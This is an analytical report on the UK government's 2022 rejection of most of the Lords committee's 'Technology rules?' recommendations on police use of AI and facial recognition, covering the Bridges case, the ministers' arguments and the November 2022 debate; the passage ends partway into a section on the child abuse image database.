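# The UK government's 2022 response to the Lords report "Technology rules?" and the committee's reaction

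## What the committee proposed and how police technology was governed

The Justice and Home Affairs Committee's *Technology rules?* (2022) is a report to the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber of the UK Parliament, on how police forces and other justice bodies in England and Wales use artificial intelligence and similar software. On 30 March 2022 the committee asked for an Act of Parliament to govern such tools, a national body to approve them before use, and compulsory public disclosure of where they are used. Ministers rejected most of these proposals on 23 June in the *Government Response to the Report "Technology rules?"* (2022), saying that existing law, guidance and local accountability were enough. The committee told them it was disheartened.

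### Select committees and government replies

A select committee is a group of members whom the House appoints to work on its behalf, according to the House of Lords' *Companion to the Standing Orders and Guide to the Proceedings* (2022). This committee has a standing remit covering justice and home affairs, including the criminal justice system. It can call for witnesses and documents. A majority of its members decides the text of its reports, and members who disagree cannot publish a minority report.

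The House of Lords had set up the committee only in April 2021. Its members came from several parties, and none dissented. Baroness Hamwee, a Liberal Democrat, chaired it, and its members included Lord Hunt of Wirral, a Conservative, and Lord Blunkett, a former Labour home secretary. According to the report's passage on *The inquiry and the Committee's work*, they sent their call for evidence to more than 300 possible contributors, read 55 written submissions and spoke to 20 witnesses. They also attended a meeting of the ethics committee that advises West Midlands Police.

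The committee's recommendations do not bind ministers. A new Act needs a bill that both Houses pass, and in practice that is nearly always a bill the government wants. Governments have promised to reply in writing to each select committee report, "if possible, within two months of publication", in the Companion's words. The only sanction for a late reply is mild embarrassment, because the House prints a list of overdue replies every Monday. The report was published on 30 March, so the two months ended on 30 May, and the reply came 24 days late, on 23 June. Late replies are too common to read much into this one. In a March 2026 answer, the Leader of the House counted 29 Lords committee reports since September 2024 that the government of the day had failed to answer on time (House of Lords, 2026).

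The Lords normally debate a committee's report only after the government has replied, often on a motion to "take note" of the report. They debated *Technology rules?* this way in November 2022. A committee that dislikes the government's reply can therefore write letters, question ministers and make speeches, but it cannot make ministers change their minds.

### Who decided what a police force could use

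England and Wales had 43 local police forces in 2022. Each was run by a chief constable (in London, a commissioner), who decided how to police within the law. Under this arrangement, known as operational independence, the home secretary does not tell a force whom to investigate or, ordinarily, which software to buy. In most areas, voters elected a police and crime commissioner to set the force's priorities and budget and to hold the chief constable to account. In a few places, including London and Greater Manchester, a mayor had that job. A national inspectorate examined how efficient and effective forces were. It could publicly criticise a force's use of technology but could not order the force to stop.

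A chief constable who wanted a facial recognition system, or a program that scored people's risk of offending, needed no national approval. In a passage quoted by the Law Gazette, the committee said forces were "free to individually commission whatever tools they like", and it called the result "a new Wild West". By "advanced technologies" the committee meant AI and other algorithmic tools that help to discover, deter, rehabilitate or punish people who break the law. The Stack, a technology news site, highlighted one tool in the report that predicts how likely a person is to commit an offence in the next two years, and others that help to assign prisoners to security categories.

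Several laws applied to police use of these tools. Data protection law, chiefly the Data Protection Act 2018, required forces to handle personal data lawfully and fairly, and to assess the risks in writing before starting any processing likely to endanger people's rights. It also restricted significant decisions based "solely on automated processing". That restriction does not apply when a person takes the decision, so its value depends on whether the person really weighs the computer's output or simply approves it. The Human Rights Act 1998 required the police to respect the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights, including the Article 8 right to private life. A force may interfere with that right only "in accordance with the law" and in a proportionate way. The Equality Act 2010 required every public body to give due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, as part of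 the public sector equality duty. Police powers came partly from the common law, which lets officers take reasonable steps to prevent and detect crime, and partly from statutes such as the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which covers fingerprints, DNA samples and photographs of people under arrest.

Most of this law is general. It requires a force to be fair and proportionate but does not specify how accurate a face-matching program has to be. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, told the committee that for AI it was "not clear that there is an effective existing legal framework". The Metropolitan Police also wanted new rules, and asked for a code of practice covering types of technology, such as biometrics and data analytics, rather than individual products.

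The committee also counted about 30 bodies that had some role in governance and were meant to apply or explain the rules. Its list, which The Stack reproduced, has exactly 30 entries. The press notice for the report, the House of Lords' *Police use of advanced technologies must not undermine human rights* (2022), put the figure at "more than 30". That is also defensible, because one entry combines the National Police Chiefs' Council with its eleven co-ordination committees and another covers all the ethics committees of individual forces.

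The list of 30 includes the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, and the Forensic Science Regulator, but also a funding scheme, the Royal Statistical Society and an initiative called Police Rewired. Only a few of the 30 could compel a police force to do anything. The list therefore does little to show that police technology was heavily regulated, but it is fairly good evidence for the committee's view that an officer looking for guidance, or a citizen wanting to complain, would struggle to work out who was responsible.

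### The Bridges judgment

By 2022 the courts had tested these general laws against one police tool. South Wales Police had piloted live facial recognition with software called AFR Locate, which extracts faces from a live camera feed and compares them automatically with a watchlist (*R (Bridges) v CC South Wales*, Court of Appeal, 2020). Edward Bridges, backed by the civil liberties group Liberty, challenged its use in Cardiff on 21 December 2017 and 27 March 2018, when he had been in the city. The High Court found for the police, but on 11 August 2020 the Court of Appeal allowed his appeal on three of five grounds. It held that the force's use of the software interfered with private life and was not "in accordance with the law", because its policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to deploy the cameras. The force had also failed to carry out a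 proper data protection impact assessment and to comply with the equality duty (Tomlinson, 2020), as it had never satisfied itself that the software was free of racial or sex bias. The barrister Hugh Tomlinson, writing in *Case Law*, called the case the first successful legal challenge to the technology. Bridges lost on a narrower point about a policy document and on proportionality, where the judges agreed with the High Court that the benefits of the two deployments outweighed their effect on him. Deka Chambers' *Judgment in Bridges* (2020) described the outcome as "a narrow victory", which seems right, because the court neither banned live facial recognition nor held that Parliament had to pass a new Act first. A force that wrote tighter policies, assessed the risks properly and checked for bias could use it again.

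### What the committee asked for

The committee wanted an Act of Parliament to set general principles, and regulations under the Act to set detailed minimum standards. The government had already endorsed a set of principles for AI, and the committee wanted them in statute, with transparency among them. It left the detail to regulations because it expected the objection that a detailed Act would stifle innovation. Ministers can amend regulations far more quickly than Parliament can amend an Act.

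Next came a single national body, independent, with a basis in statute and its own budget. Its main work would be certification. SCL's *Justice and Home Affairs Committee publishes report on new technologies* (2022), a summary from the Society for Computers and Law that keeps close to the report's wording, gives the sequence:

1. The body sets minimum scientific standards, and ministers turn them into regulations.
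2. It evaluates each tool against the standards before any force deploys it.
3. If the tool passes, the body certifies it, and forces may buy it.
4. After a transition period, tools already in use have to pass as well.

The committee compared the certificate to a "kitemark", the British quality mark found on products such as crash helmets and smoke alarms. Forces would still choose among the certified products. They would also still have to judge whether each deployment was necessary and proportionate, as Baroness Hamwee told the Lords (Hansard, *Technology Rules*, 2022). Certification would therefore have addressed only part of what went wrong in South Wales. A national evaluation could have tested the software for bias once for all 43 forces, but it would not have settled who belonged on a watchlist in Cardiff.

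The committee asked the government to say in what circumstances it would be willing to impose a moratorium, a temporary halt on the use of a technology. It also wanted the national body to have the power to refuse certification to new tools in those circumstances. It did not call for an immediate moratorium on live facial recognition or any other technology, although some accounts overstate what it asked for.

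Two of the committee's proposals dealt with secrecy. The government already had an algorithmic transparency standard, a template for public bodies to publish details of the algorithms they used, but completing it was voluntary. The committee wanted to make it compulsory for every advanced algorithm that was used in applying the law and affected individuals, directly or indirectly, with penalties for bodies that left their entries incomplete. These entries would form a public register. The committee argued that without one, it was virtually impossible to find out where an algorithm was in use, so nobody could challenge it.

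The other was a duty of candour, an obligation to be open that is more familiar from the health service. The press notice said that the committee "calls for a duty of candour on the police", but in the recommendation itself the committee only urged the government to consider what level of openness would be appropriate to require.

Officers had no mandatory training in technologies such as facial recognition, and the committee had heard that users tended to assume the computer was right. It asked for compulsory training for officers and officials who use advanced technologies, and for people who work in the administration of justice. Inspectors would check that the training had happened and that staff had a way to challenge an algorithm's output. Manufacturers would have to design their products to show users what they need to interpret a result, including some indication of how certain it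 is. The committee also wanted the Home Office to commission research into how predictive algorithms affect people's decisions.

The committee proposed requiring an impact assessment each time a police force used a tool in a new context or for a new purpose. Data protection law already required one for risky uses of personal data, and South Wales Police had lost a court case partly because its assessment was inadequate. The committee's assessments would be broader, also covering bias, weaknesses in the technology and its data, and wider effects on society and equality. They would be available to the public.

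The committee recommended better procurement guidelines and support to turn police forces into "proficient customers", because sellers of the technology knew far more than the buyers. Elizabeth Joh, a law professor, warned the committee about free trials that leave a customer facing heavy costs to opt out. The committee tried to obtain a standard contract to check, for instance, who owned the input and output data, but failed because of commercial confidentiality.

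A few forces, with West Midlands Police in the lead, had ethics committees to advise them on whether a proposed tool was acceptable. The Lords committee wanted the Home Office to "encourage and facilitate" more of these, locally or regionally. It asked for a statutory footing only for a national data ethics body, which the government was already working on. The government replied that ethics groups should not be compulsory in every force or have a basis in statute. Judging by SCL's summary, this rejected more than the committee had requested.

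The committee's remaining requests were for a review to consolidate the crowded governance structures, a "one-stop shop" of national guidance that would bring together the relevant law and practical advice, and a taskforce to settle who is accountable when a tool fails or someone misuses it. The committee had found no clear line of accountability in such cases, and therefore no satisfactory way for those affected to get redress.

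## The government's case for relying on existing law

On 12 January 2022, eleven weeks before the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee reported, Kit Malthouse, the minister for crime and policing, told its members why he did not think police technology needed a new law. Malthouse, who held office in both the Home Office and the Ministry of Justice, described the government's enthusiasm for the technology as "enormous". The committee's transcript of the session, *New technologies and the application of the law* (2022), contains much of the reasoning that the government repeated in its response that June.

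### Malthouse's evidence

Malthouse argued that police forces already worked inside a "web of legislation": the Data Protection Act, the Human Rights Act, the Equality Act, the Police and Criminal Evidence Act and the common law. These laws mostly set out principles, such as proportionality, that apply to a new tool as soon as a force starts using it, whereas a rule about one kind of software requires Parliament to legislate first. Malthouse doubted that anyone could design better principles without knowing what technology was coming, and he saw the alternative as a new Act for every invention. He compared the problem to police use of force, where the law sets principles for when officers may use force but does not prescribe how they escalate it.

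Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the committee and a former director of Liberty, objected that Parliament had written a specific statute for arrests and searches but had left a "statutory vacuum" around facial recognition and other tools, some of them far more intrusive. Malthouse replied that much of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act was itself a matter of principles. That is a fair answer to anyone who wants Parliament to regulate software in detail, but the committee later proposed an Act of general principles, with the detail in regulations that ministers could amend. To rebut that proposal, the government needs to make the stronger claim that the principles already in force are enough.

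Malthouse said the technology could be tested in court. A defendant can call an expert to challenge it, and the judge can exclude the evidence. He recalled that experts had disputed whether early Gatso speed cameras were correctly calibrated and whether the white bars on the road were in the right place. He thought the defendant's right to test a tool would override even the manufacturer's commercial secrecy. Parliament had also just put the Forensic Science Regulator on a statutory footing, so that courts could compare evidence with an official standard. Disputes about whether a force was acting lawfully could go to judicial review, as one involving South Wales Police had.

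Court scrutiny works best for tools whose output becomes evidence, such as a speed camera reading when a driver contests a charge. Software used to decide which streets to patrol rarely produces evidence that a barrister can challenge. If officers stop someone because of a false match and then release them, there is no trial at which that person can complain.

Outside the courts, Malthouse relied on police and crime commissioners for oversight. He gave the hypothetical example of Lancashire Police wanting software to predict who was likely to be a murderer. The force would not necessarily tell him, but it would tell its elected commissioner. It would have to comply with the same Acts as every other force and consider any local ethics or scrutiny committee it had. He thought this arrangement was right because a force depends first on the trust of local people, and because national scrutiny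 would be "quite unwieldy" given the variety of tools on trial. As minister, he had no power to remove a chief constable or a commissioner.

He acknowledged that local decisions were not always good. He said that forces varied in their skill at assessing and buying technology, and that Greater Manchester Police had bought a computer system, iOPS, that became "a terrible problem and a headache".

Malthouse was most persuasive when he described how rules should develop as a technology matures. He thought a chief constable should be free to try a new product, and sometimes to fail with it. If it proves useful, police bodies and regulators write guidelines. Once it is mature, the government can mandate standards and certify it. The general laws apply throughout. Malthouse said that new speed cameras regularly came to him for certification, and he mentioned Tasers as another example. He objected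 only to certifying products too soon, because he did not want to "choke off this stuff at the early stage".

But officers know least about how often a tool goes wrong in the early stage, when they may already be using it on the public. Malthouse accepted that new weapons need testing before a force acquires them, so even he did not want every technology to begin with unrestricted experiment. The case for early experiment depends largely on whether software that can lead to someone's arrest is more like a weapon or ordinary office equipment.

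He also left several questions open. He told Chakrabarti "I am not saying no" to putting transparency into law, and said he would have to think about halting the use of uncertified tools. By June the government had decided against both.

### The reasons for each refusal

On legislation, the government wrote that "there are already many safeguards" and that the existing framework requires forces to use new technologies safely and ethically. Computer Weekly's *Government rejects Lords police tech inquiry recommendations* quotes the response at length on this and most of the other refusals. The Home Office had explained its thinking more fully in *Written evidence (NTL0055)*, which it sent to the committee in November 2021. It called the legal framework "already comprehensive" and cited the Bridges case, in which, on its reading, the Court of Appeal confirmed that a legal framework for live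 facial recognition existed and found fault with how South Wales Police applied it. The College of Policing, the professional body for the police in England and Wales, then wrote national guidance for all forces.

The Bridges case is probably the government's best evidence, because a court found a gap and the police filled it without a new Act. But the process was slow. The first deployment that Bridges challenged was in December 2017, and the guidance came out in 2022. It also needed a claimant who was willing to spend years in court, with Liberty's support.

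The government was prepared to legislate on particular problems once it understood them. The Home Office pointed to the Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 and to a bill, then before Parliament, that set conditions for extracting data from people's phones. But the government resisted a general Act covering tools that did not yet exist.

The government was "not persuaded" by the case for a national body and a certification system. It granted that certification could work in some contexts but said that it could also "create false confidence and be prohibitively costly". The worry about false confidence is reasonable. If a face-matching program passes a national test on good photographs, and a force then runs it on a dim street with a poorly chosen watchlist, the certificate may make an officer less inclined to doubt a match. The argument about cost is harder to assess, because the existing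 arrangement also costs money. If a dozen forces each want to know whether the same product works, they must pay for a dozen evaluations or some must go without.

The government objected that "Ministerial sign off and moratoriums are a resource heavy process" and could seriously delay new equipment. Malthouse had imagined forces asking every day for permission to try something. The committee's scheme would have spared ministers most of this work, because an independent body would have ruled on each tool. But forces would still have had to wait for the body to test a promising product, even if a criminal investigation needed it urgently.

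The government refused a statutory duty of transparency because it feared that such a duty could limit police disclosure to what the statute set out, according to a summary of its response. Hansard records the Liberal Democrat Baroness Ludford reading out this summary in the November 2022 debate. Malthouse had made a related point in January. He said any good chief constable would see that openness builds public trust, whereas legislation has to prescribe form and circumstances and so might stifle innovation.

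A statutory duty could reduce voluntary openness if forces were already publishing more than the statute required, but there was little sign that they were. Baroness Sanderson, a Conservative member of the committee, had told Malthouse that nobody really knew who was using what technology.

According to the same summary, the government refused to make training in these technologies compulsory for police officers and judges, saying it could not do so because training was a matter for the College of Policing and the Judicial College. For judges this is a serious constitutional point, since ministers who could dictate what judges learn might gain some influence over how they decide cases. The argument is much weaker for the police, because the Home Office funds the College of Policing and Parliament could require the training by statute.

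The government said ethics committees might give useful advice, but only MPs and elected commissioners "are empowered to act on behalf of the public". Malthouse had put it more bluntly, replying "are we not the national ethics committee?" when Lord Hunt asked him about a national ethics body.

The Home Office had a good example of an advisory group improving a project without statutory powers. The National Data Analytics Solution, a programme that it funded and West Midlands Police hosted, had built software to find cases of modern slavery that the police might otherwise have missed. The force's ethics committee asked for evidence that the team had dealt with possible bias. The team then devised a way to sample by hand the events that the algorithm had identified, and checked whether it had flagged them because of people's characteristics. It also showed that the language-processing rules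 would not rely on protected characteristics such as race. The software went on to an operational pilot in West Yorkshire only after this work. The committee was unelected and had no veto, and the government thought ethics groups should work this way, although this one existed only because West Midlands Police had chosen to set it up.

The government's answer on accountability seems to miss what the committee was asking. The government did not agree that "further central guidance on accountability is needed", because commissioners hold their local forces to account. A commissioner can criticise a chief constable for buying a bad product, but the committee also wanted to know who is responsible to the person harmed when a tool fails, which might be the officer, the force or the manufacturer. When Baroness Hamwee asked Malthouse about this in January, he replied that some of it could be governed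 by statute and gave the Forensic Science Regulator's code as an example.

### Fingerprints, DNA and human decisions

The government's individual refusals reflected a view that societies come to accept police technology over time. The government wrote that it was "important to retain a long-term perspective", and that people had once found fingerprints and DNA controversial too. Biometric Update's *UK Government rejects Lords' police inquiry's biometrics, tech recommendations* quotes a further passage, in which the government said that the organisations involved had needed to "adapt to the changing nature of policing, crime and technology". Malthouse similarly said that speed cameras had outraged drivers, who later came to accept them. If facial recognition is on the same path, a restrictive law passed when unease is greatest could deprive the police of a tool that most people will later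 take for granted.

The history of DNA retention is an awkward precedent for this argument. The government cited the automated deletion of biometric data from people who are arrested but not convicted as an example of automation that protects people. Parliament required that deletion, with exceptions, in the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 because the European Court of Human Rights had ruled in 2008 that keeping such people's DNA and fingerprints indefinitely breached their right to private life. Malthouse could reply that this fits his account, in which detailed rules follow experience. But by the time Parliament passed these rules, the police were holding the DNA profiles of hundreds of thousands of people with no conviction.

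The government's other general argument was that people would still decide whether to arrest, charge, prosecute or convict. It wrote that automation used to support a decision "is very different from automated decision making", as quoted in Computing's *Government rejects Lords proposals on police facial recognition*.

Live facial recognition illustrates the distinction. The software discards nearly all the faces it scans and flags a few possible matches, and trained officers review each match before anyone intervenes. If the system works as the Home Office describes, a false match should usually lead only to a second look by an officer, and the ordinary law on stopping and arresting people governs any further action. Malthouse added that a person working with a machine generally does better than either alone. He also said tests had found no detectable racial bias in the facial recognition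 algorithm, and Christophe Prince, a Home Office official, said the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had done the testing.

Lord Blunkett doubted that people would keep their judgement separate from the machine's, recalling a driver who had followed the satellite navigation into a field with him in the car. Malthouse agreed that the danger was real and himself raised the Post Office scandal, in which innocent people went to prison because others believed a computer system could not be wrong. He also conceded that some police understood the technology better than others. His position therefore depends heavily on officers knowing when to distrust a result, but the government declined to make their training compulsory.

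### The evidence of benefit

The government wanted more attention paid to what the technology achieves, and its main figure was a saving of £230,000 a year from retrospective facial recognition in South Wales. South Wales Police had produced the estimate, and the Home Office had already given it to the committee in November 2021. The sum is small for a force that spends hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and the Home Office said the benefit to investigations was much greater. The software produced about 100 identifications a month from CCTV images, half of which led to an outcome such as a caution or a charge. Identifications that used to take around fourteen days typically took minutes. In one case, the force quickly identified a man whom CCTV had recorded trying to abduct a woman late at night, and arrested him before he could offend again.

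These benefits are substantial, but they come from searching stored images of suspects, which is less contentious than scanning everyone who walks down a street. The evidence for live facial recognition was weaker. Trials in South Wales had led to more than 60 arrests and the Metropolitan Police's trials to eight, including one for a double count of rape. At a Cardiff music event, South Wales Police put 30 suspected members of a phone-stealing gang on the watchlist. Officers arrested one person for going equipped to steal, and nobody reported a stolen phone, whereas thieves had taken more than 220 at similar concerts. That result is encouraging, but one event is not enough to tell whether it was due to the cameras, heavier policing or the gang staying at home.

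When Baroness Primarolo, a Labour member, pressed Malthouse on evaluation, he described Operation Orochi, in which police in London used phone data to work out which drug dealers owned which "burner" phones. He said officers had arrested more than 7,400 dealers, and those who came to court pleaded guilty "90-odd per cent of the time", often on the telecoms evidence alone. He did not think he needed an academic to tell him that this worked. He may be right about Orochi, since a guilty plea is a fairly direct sign that the police found the right person. A program that predicts future offending cannot be checked this way, because if the police intervene and no crime follows, nobody can tell whether the prediction was wrong or the intervention worked. Malthouse did accept that new tools in general need rigorous scrutiny. However, Prince told the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee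 that the Home Office did not centrally hold the forces' evaluations of their facial recognition algorithms.

The government also cited opinion polls showing strong public support for police use of live facial recognition. This support is relevant to whether the police should have the technology, but not very relevant to the committee's proposals, since a person can want the police to use it and also want Parliament to regulate it.

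### What the government accepted

Computer Weekly accurately wrote that the government had "largely rejected" the report. Ministers turned down the new Act, the national body, compulsory certification and the legal duty of transparency, and the parts they accepted placed no new obligation on any police force.

The government said that the report "draws welcome attention to an increasingly important issue", and offered to "simplify and consolidate structures" where this was likely to improve consistency, accountability and transparency. The committee had asked for a full review of those structures. Malthouse had already admitted that the arrangement was "a bush, not a tree", which successive governments had added to without going back to the beginning. The offer continued existing policy, since his department had recently merged the biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner posts and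 was consulting on further simplification before the committee reported. The same consultation proposed a code of practice on police use of new technologies, which would have given forces some of the common guidance that the committee wanted, but without a dedicated Act.

On local ethics groups, the government promised to keep supporting police forces as they developed ways to get local feedback. This partly met the committee's request for encouragement from the Home Office. It fell well short of the statutory ethics committees that Baroness Sanderson, in the November debate (Hansard), listed among the recommendations the Home Office had dismissed.

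The government agreed most clearly with the committee's request for research into predictive algorithms. In paragraph 32 of its response, it committed to working with the justice system towards "better long term research and evaluation" of how such algorithms support decisions. Lord Hope of Craighead, a retired senior judge, quoted that paragraph with approval in the November debate.

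## The committee's objections and the minister's answers

Less than two weeks after the government replied, Baroness Hamwee wrote to the home secretary, Priti Patel, that the committee was "disheartened" (*Letter dated 6 July 2022 from Baroness Hamwee*, 2022). She later told the Lords that this was the strongest word she could politely use. In the letter, she also said that ministers seemed more satisfied with the current position than the evidence justified, and that other recent work had reached conclusions similar to the committee's. She hoped the minister would discuss the report in depth when the Lords debated it, and "not simply be briefed to repeat the formal response".

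The House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee did not publish any reply from Patel. Its list of publications for the inquiry includes the letter twice, posted on 5 July, a day before its official date, and again on 12 July. Neither that list nor the committee's separate list of correspondence includes a reply from any minister. Patel may have answered privately, or the letter may have been overlooked in the political turmoil that summer. Boris Johnson announced his resignation as prime minister on 7 July, and Patel left office in September.

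Hamwee had also criticised the response in public. On 29 June the barrister Matthew Ryder published the Ryder Review, an independent legal review of biometrics that called for new legislation covering public bodies and private companies. At its launch Hamwee said she could not pretend to be happy with the government's response, which she thought missed the complexity of the subject. She objected to ministers treating the committee as opponents of progress, saying its members supported innovation "but not at any cost". She told Computer Weekly that the government was "apparently satisfied" with the crowded system of oversight. Ryder's conclusions support her claim that the committee was in line with other recent work.

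On 22 November the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, hosted a workshop on the committee's findings. The committee recorded the discussion in its *Meeting note following a workshop held on 22 November 2022* (2023). Hamwee called the workshop "an important validation of our work". Baroness Sanderson recalled a police representative saying that officers had to pass an exam to become detectives and that the same should be true for technology. A speaker from another force did not want AI to become "another frontier of failure". People who attend a workshop on a report are likely to be sympathetic to it, so these remarks are weak evidence of what the police in general thought. But they show that some people in policing wanted more regulation than ministers were offering.

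### The debate in Grand Committee

The Lords debated the report on 28 November in Grand Committee, a sitting outside the main chamber where members speak but do not vote. According to Hansard, ten members spoke before Lord Sharpe of Epsom, the Home Office minister, and all ten wanted the government to do more. Five of them sat on the committee, which makes their agreement less significant. But only Sharpe defended the response, and two of its critics, Sanderson and Lord Hunt, were members of his own party. Sanderson said that the committee had thought carefully about the cost of its proposals and had not expected the government to dismiss them so firmly. Lord Ponsonby, speaking for the Labour opposition, agreed with all of the recommendations.

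Sharpe said he was sorry if members felt the response was a brush-off. He said the government was "not presently persuaded" by the committee's overall recommendations but was committed to the spirit behind them. He repeated much of the response, as Hamwee had feared, but also made some new arguments and one significant concession.

### Certification

Hamwee argued that national standards made sense because all 43 forces apply the same law, and that they would still leave each force free to choose. Baroness Ludford quoted the committee's formula, "evaluate centrally, procure locally". Hamwee also thought that certification would help manufacturers, because people are more likely to trust a product that meets an agreed standard. Baroness Chakrabarti saw an export opportunity, because other countries might adopt a good certification scheme if the UK developed one early, much as foreign companies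 choose English law for their contracts.

Baroness Primarolo asked why the justice system could not copy medicine, where the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses whether drugs work well enough for the health service to use them, and the embryology authority weighs the ethics of what is medically possible. The comparison with NICE is helpful but imperfect, because a drug does much the same thing wherever it is used, whereas the error rate of a face-matching program varies with the cameras, the lighting and the watchlist. A national body could still have tested whether a product did what its manufacturer promised, and the committee had heard good reasons to check. Sanderson quoted the security company NCC Group as saying that sellers' claims about machine learning products were often unproven. One developer had told the committee that salespeople "shout a number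 that they do not understand".

Sharpe replied that manufacturers might game the tests. If the government imposed standards before the police and their suppliers agreed on what they needed, a bad product might pass, and forces would buy it with misplaced confidence. He also said a force should not be able to use a certificate to avoid judging for itself whether a deployment is necessary and proportionate, but the committee's scheme already left that judgement to the forces.

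Gaming is a real danger, and Hamwee gave a good example. Someone at the Turing workshop had mentioned thalidomide, the sedative that caused severe birth defects in the late 1950s and early 1960s, to argue that a manufacturer can defend itself by saying it passed a test, even a badly designed one. But governments responded to thalidomide by testing medicines more strictly rather than leaving each hospital to judge a drug from the sales pitch, which is roughly how Sanderson thought police forces were buying software.

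Sharpe offered scientific advice instead of certification. In June 2021 the police had appointed a chief scientific adviser, who was developing a national strategy for science and technology, and the Home Office was helping to pay for government scientists to test how well some products performed. This was probably better than leaving forces to assess products alone, but the adviser could not stop a chief constable from buying a product that failed its tests.

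Sharpe also explained why the government accepted national control of weapons but not of software. He said bans were in place where a technology posed a risk of "lethal or less than lethal force", and that the tools in the report did not carry the same level of risk. This distinction leaves out the committee's main worry, that software might contribute to an innocent person going to prison. Chakrabarti said that Parliament would never allow arms or drugs companies to experiment on the public and then refuse to explain themselves on grounds of commercial sensitivity.

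Primarolo ended with two smaller requests that did not need an Act of Parliament. She asked Sharpe to bring the 43 police forces together to share what they knew, and to consider appointing a panel of academics and practitioners to advise on regulation. He said the government would help the police collaborate with experts, but he did not promise to do either.

### Complaints and the courts

Ministers had told the committee more than once that people could always go to court. Hamwee answered that "nothing goes to court unless someone takes it there", and that doing so takes determination, emotional energy and money. Even then, the judge decides the dispute between the parties and does not systematically evaluate the technology. Lord Paddick, a former senior officer in the Metropolitan Police, added that judges want clear laws to interpret and are reluctant to fill gaps in them.

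Sharpe conceded that going to court was "a resource-intensive process" and said it was best kept for exceptional circumstances, whereas Malthouse had relied heavily on the courts in January. Sharpe listed other bodies to which people could take their concerns. Suppose officers stop a woman because of a false facial recognition match. On Sharpe's account, she could ask the police inspectorate whether the deployment was necessary, and complain about the officers' behaviour to what he called the "independent police complaints authority", presumably meaning the Independent Office for Police Conduct. She could raise racial bias with the Equality and Human Rights Commission, and the use of her image with the Information Commissioner's Office.

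This seems unlikely to reassure her, because the inspectorate reports on police forces and does not settle individual complaints, and she would have to divide a single incident among four organisations. Hamwee said that the list confirmed the committee's point about institutional confusion. Sharpe also divided responsibility for a tool's failure, saying that the criminal law deals with crimes, regulators with data protection breaches, and contracts with poor performance. A contract might get the police force its money back, but it would not ordinarily compensate the person the officers stopped.

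All of these routes also require people to know that the police used a tool on them. Sharpe said transparency was "not optional" because the police depend on public consent, but he would not make forces publish anything under the algorithmic transparency standard. He repeated the objection that a legal duty might narrow disclosure, and added that it could turn openness into a "tick-box exercise". Several forces were exploring the standard voluntarily, and the Home Office was testing it on its own activities. Hamwee asked how the government would achieve transparency without requiring it, but did not get an answer. In mid-2023 she noted in PoliticsHome's *AI can help fight crime* that participation was still voluntary.

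### Challenging a machine's evidence

Lord Hope was interested in what happens when the output of an algorithm becomes evidence. He was not on the committee and claimed no technical expertise, but he had once presided over an appeal by a man convicted on the basis of a primitive form of facial recognition. The man said the identification was a mistake, but because of problems with legal aid he had no expert to help him challenge it. The appeal court decided this was a miscarriage of justice and set aside the conviction. At the retrial he had expert help, and the jury convicted him again.

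Hope's argument was about whether the defendant had a fair chance to test the evidence, so the second conviction does not weaken it. Malthouse had told the committee that a defendant could call an expert, but Hope's case shows that this works only if the defendant can afford one. Newer software adds a further difficulty, because a judge can exclude evidence or control how the parties use it but cannot obtain an explanation from a program that was never designed to give one. Hope therefore attached great importance to the committee's proposal to require manufacturers to build explanations into their products, so that a lawyer could find out how a tool had reached its result and cross-examine on it. He thought the government's response "hardly does justice to this crucial issue".

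Sharpe said only that the courts would decide what material the parties could use as evidence. That is true, but it does not help a judge who cannot find out how the software works.

### The precedent of 1984

Malthouse had told Chakrabarti in January that much of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act was a matter of principles, and she used those principles in her argument during the debate. Margaret Thatcher's government had passed the Act in 1984, after the Brixton riots of 1981 and Lord Scarman's report on them had exposed a crisis of confidence in the police. The Act gathered police powers into one framework, and although Parliament and ministers had updated it and its codes many times since, nobody would now consider repealing it. Chakrabarti wanted a similar Act for AI. She said it was not enough for the police to repeat "proportionality" like a mantra, because Parliament would never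 accept so little detail in the law on arrest.

The precedent is good evidence that a framework Act need not go out of date quickly, but it gives less support for legislating early. In 1984 Parliament was regulating powers that the police had exercised for generations, and it acted after things had gone badly wrong. The Act owed much to a royal commission that reported before the riots, but the government had set up that commission after a notorious case of wrongful conviction. Sharpe could fairly have said that this was his own policy of legislating once the need is clear. Chakrabarti saw the difficulty and asked Parliament to act before a scandal this time. Lord Blunkett, who could not attend, sent a message urging the government to confront the issues "before major problems arise, rather than because of them".

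Sharpe replied that "proactively regulating brings its own risks", because the government might get it wrong if it acted before it understood the technology. He said the existing system had worked well for live facial recognition, since the early deployments were only pilots and the police had learned from them and from the Bridges case. The College of Policing's national guidance partly answers the committee's complaint about training, since it requires chief officers to train their staff in how to respond to an alert, what the software can do and how far it intrudes on people. However, the guidance covers only live facial recognition, and forces were using many other technologies.

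Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who had chaired an earlier Lords committee on AI, did not think guidance was an adequate substitute for law. He said that the police were "marking their own homework" and that neither House had ever properly scrutinised facial recognition. He wanted a moratorium on its live use, and acknowledged that the committee had not gone that far.

### Ethics committees and elected officials

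Sanderson believed that specialist ethics committees with a basis in statute would involve the public and make police forces more used to accounting for themselves. Sharpe warned that they might reduce democratic oversight, because an unelected panel could overrule local decisions that elected officials were responsible for.

His warning has some force against a committee with a veto but very little against one that only gives advice, because Parliament can require a police force to consult a committee without requiring it to follow the advice. Hamwee also said that none of the ethics organisations approached their work as a way of overriding democracy.

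The argument also depends on elected officials providing real scrutiny, and Hunt doubted that police and crime commissioners did. His own dealings with one had given him "no reassurance at all". He thought commissioners lacked the expertise to oversee fast-moving technology and, given the low turnout at some of their elections, the authority too. Turnout was about 15 per cent at the first elections in 2012 and about a third in 2021.

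Hamwee did not think Parliament could fill the gap. She treated Malthouse's remark that Parliament was already the national ethics committee as a throwaway line, and doubted its members were qualified. Rick Muir, director of the Police Foundation, a think tank, told Tech Monitor that policing needed a national technology ethics commission to review new tools and issue guidance. He rejected the claim that a commission would stifle innovation, and said the police were having to create their own framework "on the hoof".

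### The child abuse image database

The government had cited the Child Abuse Image Database in its response to show what the technology could achieve. The database combines the indecent images of children that police forces and the National Crime Agency find, so that investigators across the country can work from the same collection. According to the Home Office's *Pioneering new tools to be rolled out in fight against child abusers*, police forces began using it in December 2014, and it held 13 million images by 2019.

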